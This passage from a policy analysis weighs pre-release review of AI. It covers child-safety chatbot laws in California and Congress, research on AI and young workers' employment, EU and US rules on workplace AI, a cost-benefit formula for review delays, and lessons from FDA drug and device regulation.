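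The final text of *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a company, from July 1, 2027, to assess the risks to children before it launches a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. If the company lets children use the chatbot, it must by default turn off memory and notifications and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change those settings. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child or flattering a child excessively.

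An independent auditor must later check that the company is complying. Existing chatbots need a first audit by January 1, 2029, and chatbots first launched after that date need one before launch. Further audits follow every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, which could leave out many specialist companion apps.

As a form of review before release, the law is weaker than it sounds:

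- The company assesses its own product, and no official has to approve the result.
- An updated chatbot needs a new audit before release only if the company's own assessment shows an increased risk to children, so a company that finds no increase avoids the cost.
- The auditor examines policies, controls and records of testing. The law does not require the auditor to open an account as a 13-year-old and see what happens.
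- A family can sue over missing safeguards that cause actual harm, but not over a missing risk assessment.

Legislators also softened the bill over the summer. The June version required annual audits, gave researchers access to anonymised audit data and required companies to alert a linked parent within 12 hours of detecting a substantial risk. The final law lets a company respond to an imminent threat of suicide by connecting the child directly to a crisis line instead of alerting a parent. But legislators also added bans on simulated romance and on encouraging emotional reliance, which make the law stricter about companionship.

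### Bans, parental controls and a duty of care

Congress has mostly considered other approaches. The GUARD Act, sponsored by Senator Josh Hawley, would ban AI companions for minors and make companies criminally liable for some sexual conversations with children. It would also require age verification for all chatbots, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 in April 2026. In June, New York's legislature passed its own ban on companion chatbots for under-18s, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

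A ban on companion chatbots would not require testing how well a chatbot behaves, but someone would have to decide which chatbots are companions. California's definition depends on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which can include ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Companies have an interest in a narrower definition. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that they have been trying to get key products exempted from state rules. If a ban covered only apps sold as companions, teenagers could turn to a general assistant for the same friendship.

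The CHATBOT Act, from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, relies on parents. As introduced, it would require family accounts and parental consent for children under 13, limit addictive features and ban targeted advertising to minors, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*. Parental controls let families with different views of what is appropriate set their own rules. They help least when parents are too busy to use them or contribute to the harm.

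Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would impose a duty of care to protect children from foreseeable harm. *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (Blackburn, 2026) compares it to the duty that makers of coffee pots and operators of theme parks already have. The duty would still apply after every update, and a regulator wouldn't have to foresee each danger. But a company may not learn what counts as reasonable care until a court has considered an injured child's case. Blackburn's draft would also ban companion chatbots for minors.

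| Approach | Main example | When it acts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on chatbots capable of specified harms | AB 1064, California | Before a child gets access | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| Risk assessment and audit | Adam's Law, California | Before launch, then every two years | Signed; main duties begin in July 2027 |
| Ban on companions for minors | GUARD Act | Before a child gets access | Approved in committee in April; no Senate vote appears to have followed |
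| Parental controls | CHATBOT Act | While a child uses the product | Approved in committee on August 5; not law |
| Duty of care | Blackburn's bill | Mainly after harm | Released as a discussion draft in March |
| Lawsuits | Setzer and Raine cases | After harm | Setzer settled; other cases were pending in July |

The House passed a separate package on children's online safety in June, but its differences from the Senate's bills left the outcome unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). States have been more active, with about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would leave state child-safety laws in force.

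### Privacy, lost help and free speech

Every rule that treats children differently needs a way to recognise them. If all chatbots have to verify users' ages, adults must also prove theirs, perhaps with an identity document or a face scan, before asking about a medical condition or a divorce. Ambrose (2026), writing for a technology policy think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age-verification bills copy measures that have already failed on social media. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms.

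Adam's Law uses a less intrusive method. A parent enters a child's age when setting up a phone or computer, and the device tells apps only which of four age brackets the user is in. A company can also skip the age check and give every user the protections meant for children. An age bracket reveals much less than an identity document, but the method fails when a child borrows an adult's laptop. Lawmakers who choose it accept that some children will get past the check in order to protect adults' privacy. That seems right for a homework assistant and more doubtful for an app that offers sexual role play.

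Restrictions also take away help that some teenagers value. Research quoted by the California committee describes users who find comfort in a companion that is always available and does not judge them, often alongside their human friendships. A two-hour daily limit could cut off a student halfway through revising for an exam. Alerting parents could endanger a teenager who is hiding from them, and Adam's Law makes an exception where an alert risks serious harm. The digital rights group EFF objects to Congress making these choices for everyone. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, calls that bill a "one-size-fits-all mandate". The industry group CCIA similarly objects to rules that replace parents' discretion.

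Courts may strike down some of these rules, as they have many state laws on children's online safety. The Florida judge in Setzer's case declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech and let the family proceed as though the chatbot were a defective product. The case then settled, so no higher court reviewed the decision. California's committee staff argue that a model's output is not human expression. They cite Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion, in a 2024 social media case, that constitutional protection may weaken as an AI system acts with less human direction. They add that an adult could be held legally liable for saying to a child most of what the bill restricts.

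That last argument supports rules against sexual conversations and encouraging suicide. It doesn't support the final law's rule against excessive praise, since adults are free to flatter children. Rules on session length, memory and notifications look easier to defend because they don't depend on what the chatbot says.

### Whether review would do better than lawsuits

Lawsuits have changed products, but slowly. OpenAI announced parental controls in September 2025, about five months after Adam Raine's death and within days of his parents' lawsuit. Character.AI announced a ban on under-18s that October, almost two years after Juliana Peralta died. These changes required no new invention, and a test before launch might have prompted them before anyone was hurt.

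Unlike review, lawsuits can compensate families and force a company to hand over internal messages that an auditor might never see. California made these lawsuits easier in 2025 with a law that stops developers from escaping liability by claiming that the AI acted autonomously (California Governor's Office, 2025). But a Senate committee removed families' right to sue from another bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

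Adam's Law could help show whether audits or lawsuits work better. Large and small companies will face the same risk assessments and lawsuits, but until 2032 only those with at least $500 million in revenue will need audits. Researchers posing as teenagers could test both groups with the same secret scripts in early 2027, before the main duties begin, and every six months after that. If audits protect children, failure rates should fall further at the large companies than at the small ones around the 2029 deadline, and auditors' reports should describe faults that companies fixed before any family complained. If both groups improve together after a large jury award, more of the improvement should be attributed to liability.

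The comparison would be rough, because few companies are above the threshold and those companies also have more money and get more attention from journalists. Researchers should therefore compare how much each group's failure rate changes, rather than the rates themselves. They would also need to track which chatbots teenagers use, because audits would achieve little if children moved to unaudited apps. Suicides are too rare, and have too many causes, for a count of deaths to settle whether review protects children. A better measure would be crisis referrals, which companies must begin reporting annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention in July 2027.

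## Whether review would protect workers

AI can harm workers who have never used it. Checks before sale could do a fair amount to protect them from faulty products, but very little to stop employers from replacing them with AI. For example, a call centre might use software that monitors an employee's calls, scores them, sets his shifts and recommends his dismissal when the scores fall. A tester could check that software for errors and bias before any employer bought it. But testing would do very little for a colleague who lost her job because a chatbot now answers most of the calls, since she was replaced because a general model was useful and her employer chose to use it instead of staff.

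### Employment in exposed occupations

Researchers usually rate how much of each occupation's work a language model could do or speed up. They then compare employment in the most and least exposed occupations since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. It followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month up to June 2026 and found no sign of economy-wide job losses from AI. Employment at these firms rose about 6% over the period, and about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

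Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright. Young people's employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use AI to help with tasks.

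The researchers describe these patterns without claiming that AI caused them. In one comparison, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When the researchers adjusted for the share of workers in each occupation who had been to college, the figure halved to 9 points and was only weakly significant. Something other than AI may have hurt graduate jobs, or AI may mostly affect jobs that need a degree. The pattern is stronger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

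Government records show a similar decline. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell 12% in the most exposed industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Up to a quarter of the relative decline may be due to monetary policy. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) used the same kind of records and found a relative decline of about 16%. They made the same comparison for the years around the 2001 and 2008–2009 recessions and found declines of 15% to 18%. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those downturns, which doesn't seem to have happened this time. But Meng and Chen conclude that they can't attribute the recent fall to AI from their data.

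Interest rates are the main rival explanation. A Brookings review describes research showing that job advertisements in exposed occupations started falling in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, which fits the rise in interest rates better than it fits AI. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap they measured kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked.

The best evidence that AI has had little effect comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys to official records of pay and hours, so they didn't have to infer who used chatbots from job titles. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours. According to the paper's research summary, which covers 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, early-career jobs had fallen in such occupations, but firms adopting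 AI were not driving the fall. This is good evidence about Denmark up to December 2024, when the data end, but models have improved greatly since then.

Other studies also disagree about whether AI is hurting young workers' job prospects. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's finding that firms adopting AI slowed their junior hiring. But the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to unions, concluded in *Class of 2026* that exposure to AI does not appear to be driving the weak job market for young graduates.

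AI's total effect on jobs so far looks small. Goldman Sachs estimated in late May that AI was eliminating a net 11,000 American jobs a month, down from 16,000 two months earlier (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*). At that rate, AI would eliminate about 130,000 jobs a year, or less than 0.1% of American jobs. Atkinson and Yamco, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found only a slight effect on overall unemployment. There has been no mass displacement, though AI has probably made it harder for some young people to get a first job in occupations exposed to it. Nobody knows by how much.

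### What a reviewer could do with a job forecast

An employment assessment would require a developer to estimate, before releasing a model, which occupations it could affect and how quickly. None of the leading bills on frontier models would make this a condition of release. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill probably comes closest, since its testing programme would study serious damage to labour markets, among other harms.

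The main argument for an assessment is that it would give warning. Developers learn what a new model can do before anyone else does, and community colleges, unemployment offices and unions could use a few months' notice. Developers can produce such an assessment, as OpenAI already has. Its *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorts 921 occupations, covering 148 million American jobs, into those that face automation, reorganisation, growth or little change. It warns against treating exposure to AI as a forecast of lost jobs. A rule could make every large developer publish something comparable, so that outsiders could later check whose assessments had been right. The rule wouldn't have to let anyone block a model. Similarly, American environmental law requires federal agencies to study the effects of a major project before approving it, but doesn't require them to choose the least harmful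 option.

Basing a release decision on the assessment would be much harder, because most of what happens to workers depends on their employers. In the Danish surveys, 41% of workers at workplaces with no AI policy used chatbots. This rose to 93% where the employer encouraged chatbot use, supplied the tools and offered training. Most users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job, but an employer with the same chatbot and less work to do could have cut staff instead.

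A reviewer would also lack the most useful data, because nobody has figures on how people use a model that is not yet out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could separate uses that replace workers from uses that help them because Anthropic publishes such figures for Claude.

Reviewers would also struggle to pick out a model to refuse. By the payroll measure, young workers' shortfall rose from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Developers released many models in between, and each probably added a little to what employers could automate. A reviewer assessing any one of them would have seen a small effect and cleared the model.

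Forecasts of job losses also have a poor record. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI has become a standard part of medical imaging, and the FDA has cleared more than 500 AI imaging products. But the United States now has too few radiologists, and some hospitals have backlogs of over a month. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and an ageing population needed more scans. A regulator who had believed Hinton and blocked the software would have made the shortage worse.

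The past may be a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs, because earlier machines did a narrower range of work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. If he is right, the country will need income support and new jobs for millions of people, and delaying one model by a few months would do little for them.

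Refusing a product because it saves labour would be new in modern product regulation, though the idea is old. In 1589 Queen Elizabeth I denied William Lee a patent for his automated knitting machine because she feared it would reduce her subjects to beggars, and he later took the machine to France. The FDA checks whether imaging software is safe and works, not whether hospitals will need fewer radiologists. The whole benefit of many products is that they save labour, which lowers prices or lets a small clinic offer a service it could not have staffed. Weighing that benefit against lost wages is a political choice about who should gain and lose from new technology, and officials who test models have no special competence to make it.

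### The EU's rules on AI that manages people

Software that manages workers is easier to review because it has a defined purpose. The European Union's AI Act relies on that purpose, classifying AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to recruit or select staff, decide on pay, promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to someone's behaviour or personal traits, or monitor performance. The reason, according to the Act's *Recital 57*, is that such systems can affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights. In an example from the European Commission, a firm's AI tool for screening apprenticeship applications counts as high-risk because it materially influences who gets the job.

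The company that develops such a system, called the provider, must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, a law firm's copy of the relevant part of the Act, sets out the requirements. In outline, the provider has to show that:

- it has identified the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduced them
- its training and test data are relevant and representative enough, and it has looked for bias in them
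- the system keeps logs, so that someone can later trace what it did
- employers get instructions that explain its accuracy and limits
- a person can oversee the system and override its output
- it is accurate, reliable and secure enough for its purpose

Providers of employment systems check all this themselves, under a procedure in Annex VI of the EU AI Act called internal control. The provider examines its own quality management and technical documents against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark that European law requires on many products, and registers the system in an EU database. No official or outside auditor has to agree first. National authorities can demand the documents later, and can order a provider to fix or withdraw a system that breaks the rules. This is closer to how American carmakers certify their own cars than to drug approval.

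The Act also puts duties on employers, which matter because employers can use a fair tool unfairly. They must assign a competent person to oversee the system, and must tell workers and their representatives before using it on workers. The Act bans most software intended to read workers' emotions, regardless of who has assessed it.

A system that passes the assessment can still make working life worse. A scheduling tool might be accurate, unbiased and well documented, and still give workers only four days' notice of their shifts. Workers often object to what the employer wants a tool to do, and the assessment only checks whether it does what its maker says. Yusifli, a doctoral researcher who has analysed the Act's employment rules, argues that a product-safety approach doesn't adequately address the employer's greater power.

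None of the high-risk duties is in force yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending law moved the date they apply to employment systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says the amendment aims to simplify the Act, reduce the burden on companies and address acknowledged problems in implementing it. The main practical problem was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards providers were supposed to follow, and some countries had been slow to appoint enforcement authorities.

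The delay leaves workers without these protections for another 16 months. It also shows how much a check before sale depends on preparatory work, such as setting standards. A provider told to prove that its data are "representative" needs to know what would count as proof. Without standards, companies would have had to guess, which would have been expensive for careful ones and would have let careless ones declare almost anything sufficient.

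### American laws on automated management

American states have mostly regulated how employers use AI rather than the AI products themselves. California nearly enacted the strictest such rule, SB 7, which supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have required employers to tell workers about automated systems used in decisions about them, and barred employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss anyone. The legislature passed the bill in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notice requirements were so broad that they would cover even harmless tools. Supporters proposed a revised bill in 2026.

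| Law or bill | What it requires | When it applies | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | An independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, with published results | Before use, then every year | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Colorado's AI Act | Reasonable care against discrimination, and impact assessments by employers | Before use and during it | Passed in 2024; legislators postponed it before it took effect |
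| Illinois's HB 3773 | Notice that an employer is using AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal, and a ban on discriminatory use | During use | In force since January 2026 |
| California's SB 7 | Notice, and a human decision on discipline and dismissal | Before use and during it | Vetoed in October 2025 |

New York City's law is the nearest American equivalent to a check before use, and its early record is discouraging. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked the websites of 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Many of the others may have complied, because the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with a bad audit also had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply. For audits to work, legislators would need to define the covered tools more clearly and assign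 someone to find employers that should have published an audit but didn't.

Unions have also backed narrower state laws about particular occupations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the Teamsters supported a Massachusetts bill to require a human safety operator in autonomous vehicles, and that Oregon had passed a bill, backed by its nurses' association, to stop AI systems from using the title "nurse". The Massachusetts bill would protect drivers' jobs directly, because no autonomous vehicle could run without someone in it. But it would also remove most of the savings that attract companies to these vehicles, so customers would pay for the protection. Legislators would be making that choice openly and for one occupation, whereas an official deciding whether to release a general model would be making it for every occupation at once.

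### Layoff reports, bargaining and retraining

The best-known federal proposal on job losses would collect information. In November 2025 Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. The bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it. The department would publish the totals. The bill has not become law.

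The question about unfilled vacancies is the most useful one. If employers are mainly hiring fewer young people, a count of layoffs will miss most of the effect. Human resources executives see AI's influence more in merged roles and in jobs that companies avoid filling than in dismissals, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

Any such report depends on employers being honest and understanding their own decisions. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because investors like to hear about efficiency, or leave AI out to avoid bad publicity. New York State added a question about automation to the layoff notices employers file in March 2025, and early press reports found no company that had answered yes. Combining employers' reports with payroll data would make it easier to spot implausible answers.

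Bargaining rights would let workers influence an employer's decision to adopt an AI tool. The AFL-CIO's member unions wrote that changes "must never be shoved down the throats of a workforce", Axios reported. German law requires an employer with an elected works council to get the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff. This is a form of approval before use, but workers' representatives hold the veto instead of the government. They know the workplace and can accept a tool on conditions, for example that managers may not use its scores to dismiss anyone. American unions can negotiate similar terms in contracts, but only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union.

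Companies and politicians support retraining more readily than any other remedy. It helps people who have lost a job and can move to another. It is less suited to graduates who have not yet been hired, because they have no employer to pay for a course and may not qualify for help without having been laid off. Retraining also requires some idea of which jobs will still exist when the course ends.

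### The workforce title of the Great American AI Act

The workforce title of the Great American AI Act, the House discussion draft of June 2026, mostly concerned education and data, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Its most concrete duty for employers came from a change to the law that already requires 60 days' notice of many mass layoffs. If AI was a "substantial factor" in a layoff, the notice would have to describe the AI, estimate the share of job losses due to it and report any earlier attempt to retrain staff.

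The draft would also have the Labor Department choose at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI and publish yearly employment forecasts for them, looking two, four and eight years ahead. Each forecast would give a range, and the department would regularly publish how accurate its earlier forecasts had been. A separate competition would reward better tests of AI's ability to automate occupations. Anyone who wants employment assessments before release should want this record first, because within a few years it would show the public whether anyone can predict these effects well enough to act on the predictions.

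The draft offered much less to workers who lost their jobs. It ordered a study of a possible assistance programme, modelled on existing help for people displaced by foreign trade, but did not create the programme. It gave workers no right to bargain over AI or to challenge an automated decision.

Employers' groups liked the draft's education and workforce provisions. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reported that the technology industry group NetChoice supported them but disliked the audits of developers. SHRM, the association of human resources professionals, called the proposals important contributions.

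In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union rejected the whole draft with a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense. They objected mainly to preemption, saying that the draft would block responsible state laws and place trust in a few billionaires who had not earned it. They did not discuss the draft's workforce title. The AFL-CIO (2025) had made a similar case against an earlier proposal to stop states from regulating AI, saying that only states were addressing harms such as worker surveillance and algorithmic firing.

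This objection seems overstated for automated management. The text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) would have overridden state laws on developing models but not laws on using them. Fisher Phillips (2026), a law firm that represents employers, also concluded that state rules on AI in employment decisions would survive. Illinois could have kept its notice law, and California could have passed another version of SB 7.

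The unions' argument about replacement was stronger. The draft defined development to include a developer's evaluation of a model before release, so for three years a state probably could not have required an assessment of the model's effect on jobs. Unions and their allies want federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", in the words of a joint letter published by the Economic Policy Institute, so that states can add protections as AI changes.

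The sponsors dropped the workforce title when they turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act. That also removed the new layoff notices and the scored forecasts, which had drawn little of the criticism.

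## What delay costs and how to weigh it against protection

Delaying an AI model's release deprives its users of a small benefit each day, but it may prevent a single disaster. People who favour review tend to focus on the disaster, and opponents on the lost benefits. Combining the two in one calculation requires several guesses, so it doesn't settle the argument, but it does show which guesses matter most.

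### A break-even formula

Review before release is worth its cost when

*p* × *u* × *H* > *D* × *V* + *C*

The left side is the harm that review prevents on average, and the right side is what review costs.

- *H* is the damage, in dollars, if the harm happens.
- *p* is the chance that review prevents it. The model has to be capable of causing the harm, testers have to notice, and somebody has to act on what they find. If each of these has a 50% chance, *p* is only 12.5%.
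- *u* is the share of the damage that nobody could correct after release, however fast the developer reacted. It is close to 100% for an open-weight model that helps people make weapons, and much lower for a chatbot that flatters its users until the developer retrains it.
- *D* is the number of days that review adds, averaged over all the models reviewed. If nine models in ten wait 10 days and the tenth waits 110, *D* is 20. Days when the developer would have been running its own tests anyway don't count.
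- *V* is the value lost on each of those days.
- *C* is the cost of compliance, including lawyers, secure facilities and the testers' salaries.

*V* should include only what the new model adds to the models people already have. When OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back from the public for 13 days, its customers still had ChatGPT and lost only the improvement. Harm should be counted the same way. If an attacker can get equally good help from an older model, holding back the new one prevents nothing and *p* is close to zero. It is inconsistent to call a model revolutionary when counting its benefits and ordinary when counting its risks, or the reverse.

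Review may also only postpone a harm. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model in four months, review prevents an attack only if defenders use those months to fix their systems.

### Two worked examples

The numbers in both examples are illustrative, not estimates.

In the first case, the government holds a hosted model with strong hacking skills for 30 days. There is a 2% chance that someone would use the model for an attack costing $1 billion, and review would stop half of such attacks, so *p* is 1%. If the attack happened after release, the developer could avoid a fifth of the damage by cutting off the attacker. Ten million people would each gain 10 cents a day from using this model instead of its predecessor.

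In the second, a companion app goes through a 90-day child-safety test. The app would have 500,000 users, a quarter of them under 18, and each user would gain 5 cents a day over what existing apps offer. There is a 30% chance that the app has a fault that would seriously harm 100 children, at a cost of $100,000 each. The test would lead the company to fix such a fault 80% of the time, so *p* is 24%. Without the test, complaints would lead the company to fix the fault in time to avoid half the harm.

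| | 30-day hold on a model | 90-day test of an app |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that review prevents the harm (*p*) | 1% | 24% |
| Share that nobody could correct later (*u*) | 80% | 50% |
| Damage (*H*) | $1 billion | $10 million |
| **Expected protection** | **$8 million** | **$1.2 million** |
| Days added (*D*) | 30 | 90 |
| Value lost per day (*V*) | $1 million | $25,000 |
| Compliance (*C*) | $2 million | $250,000 |
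| **Expected cost** | **$32 million** | **$2.5 million** |

Neither review is worth its cost on these numbers, but modest changes reverse both answers.

| Change | Protection | Cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: selected customers, who account for 60% of the value, get it at once | $8 million | $14 million | No |
| Model: the same, and review starts early enough to add only 10 days | $8 million | $6 million | Yes |
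| Model: full 30-day hold, but the attack would cost $10 billion | $80 million | $32 million | Yes |
| App: adults get it at once and only children wait | $1.2 million | $0.8 million | Yes |
| App: everyone waits, but the test takes two weeks | $1.2 million | $0.6 million | Yes |

A staged release reduces the harm from delay because the people who would benefit most get access while testing continues. It may also increase protection by giving defenders a head start. But this depends on choosing customers who won't misuse the model or let it leak, and an adults-only app needs a working age check.

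The result for the model depends heavily on *V*, which nobody appears to have measured for any of the delays of 2026. If users gained 2 cents a day instead of 10, the original 30-day hold would break even. For the app, the length of the test matters more. Testers can run thousands of scripted conversations in two weeks, and even a 90-day test would miss slow harms such as dependence. The result for the app also depends on the dollar value assigned to a child's suffering. American agencies usually value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a one-in-four chance of preventing a single suicide would justify the full 90 days.

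The formula is least helpful for catastrophes. Suppose the worst case were a pandemic that did $1 trillion of irreversible harm. The 30-day hold would be worth its $32 million cost if it had at least about a 1 in 31,000 chance of preventing the pandemic. No test can distinguish a chance of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100,000, though only the first would justify the hold. For risks like these, people have to choose how cautious to be without knowing the odds.

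### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Drug regulation has the longest record of harm from both delay and haste. A West German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in 1957. Doctors in dozens of countries prescribed it to pregnant women, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe deformities. The drug never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking the applicant for more evidence until the damage in Europe became known.

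In terms of the formula, Americans lost very little from this delay because they had other sedatives, and it prevented harm that no recall could have undone. But the FDA's tests did not discover that thalidomide caused deformities; the application was still under review when the news arrived. The agency might well have approved the drug eventually, according to a Cato Institute (2024) article on it. The wait protected Americans because people elsewhere had taken the drug first, though it did not protect all of them, since the company had given the drug to some American doctors for experimental use.

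Congress responded with the 1962 law that required companies to prove their drugs worked and stopped them from selling a drug just because the FDA had not objected in time. The economist Peltzman (1973) tried to measure the law's effect in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

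To estimate how much of the fall was due to the law, Peltzman modeled the number of new drugs introduced each year from 1948 to 1962, based mainly on the size of the drug market. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, roughly 25 more than companies introduced. A comparison with Britain, which had not passed the law, provided a rough check. The United States had introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

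A fall in new drugs could still be good for patients if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would soon have stopped prescribing useless drugs, but the drugs introduced just before 1962 kept their market share for the next four years. Hospitals were slow to adopt them at first, then bought nearly as large a share as everyone else. He estimated the net loss to patients at $330–400 million a year, about the same as a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

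The finding about the number of drugs is stronger than the finding about patients' welfare. The prediction rests on 15 years of data, and doctors can keep prescribing a drug that doesn't work. Reviews by the American Medical Association gave some sign that ineffective drugs had been more common before 1962. Most importantly for the debate over AI, Peltzman did not count the law's effects on safety in this calculation, so the estimated loss leaves out any disasters the law prevented.

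### What faster drug reviews did

Thirty years later, in 1992, Congress moved in the other direction. Drug companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency had to meet target dates for most decisions. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, compared sales, review times and later withdrawals. They estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that the policy led to the loss of at most about 56,000. For that upper limit, they attributed every later withdrawal to the policy and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

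The gain and the cost look closer in dollars. Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the cost of reduced safety at most at $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. The lowest estimate of the gain is only slightly larger than the highest estimate of the cost.

The target dates also had a side effect. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that the FDA approved an unusual number of drugs just before its deadlines. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 6.9 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 3.3 times the odds of a new warning of the most serious kind. The FDA had disputed an earlier version of this research, saying its own figures showed no statistically significant difference in withdrawals. Its drug chief said the agency "won't approve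 a drug if we are not ready", as CTV News reported in *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. The researchers rechecked their numbers and stood by them.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because patients can gain from faster reviews on average even if officials make worse decisions in the last few weeks before a deadline. It also seems possible to save time without making decisions worse. Under a programme for promising new treatments, the FDA works more closely with companies during trials. *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2022) found that the programme shortened clinical development by 23% and had no effect on safety afterwards.

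The value of speed varies enormously with the product. Delaying a pandemic vaccine by a month does far more harm than delaying a seventh similar painkiller. *Peltzman Revisited*, an economics paper that applies the 1973 approach to recent cases, finds "unprecedented net benefits" from accelerated vaccine approval in 2020.

### Medical devices and the cost of going first

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) studied three decades of American medical device approvals and found that the first device in a category spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the next one. For high-risk devices, the extra time cost at least 7% of the total expense of bringing the device to market. Small companies were less likely to be first in a category.

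The novelty of the technology explained little of the wait for approval. Approval times fell when the FDA published objective guidelines, which suggests that part of the delay came from companies and officials working out what evidence would be enough. The developer of the first AI model at a new level of ability would probably have the same problem, and published criteria would help most in such cases.

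Strict testing can still be worth a long wait. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) studied coronary stents, the small tubes that keep heart arteries open, from 2004 to 2013. Europe required evidence that a stent was safe, while the United States usually also required a large trial to show that it worked. European doctors got new stents 10 months earlier and had 39 to choose from, compared with 11 in the United States. But researchers had published a trial for only 20% of the stents sold only in Europe, compared with 85% of those the FDA had approved.

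European doctors used a stent more, and more steadily, while it was in American trials, as one would expect if they were learning from the results. Use of stents outside those trials showed neither pattern. Grennan and Town used a model of the market to estimate that requiring more testing before sale would have increased total benefit in Europe by 3–7%. The best trials would have been at least 16 months longer than Europe's rules required, or about as long as the United States required.

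For lower-risk devices, however, the evidence favors easier approval. The Cato Institute's *Regulating the Innovators*, a summary of research by Parker Rogers, estimates that easing approval for about 2,500 types of moderate-risk device could bring benefits of up to $55 billion a year. The case for long tests therefore seems to depend on how badly a product can fail. It also matters who reports the delays. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports that until 2026, the claim that Europe's newer device rules slow innovation rested largely on manufacturers' own accounts. Claims about delays to AI releases similarly rest largely on developers' accounts today.

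### Apps after the EU's privacy law

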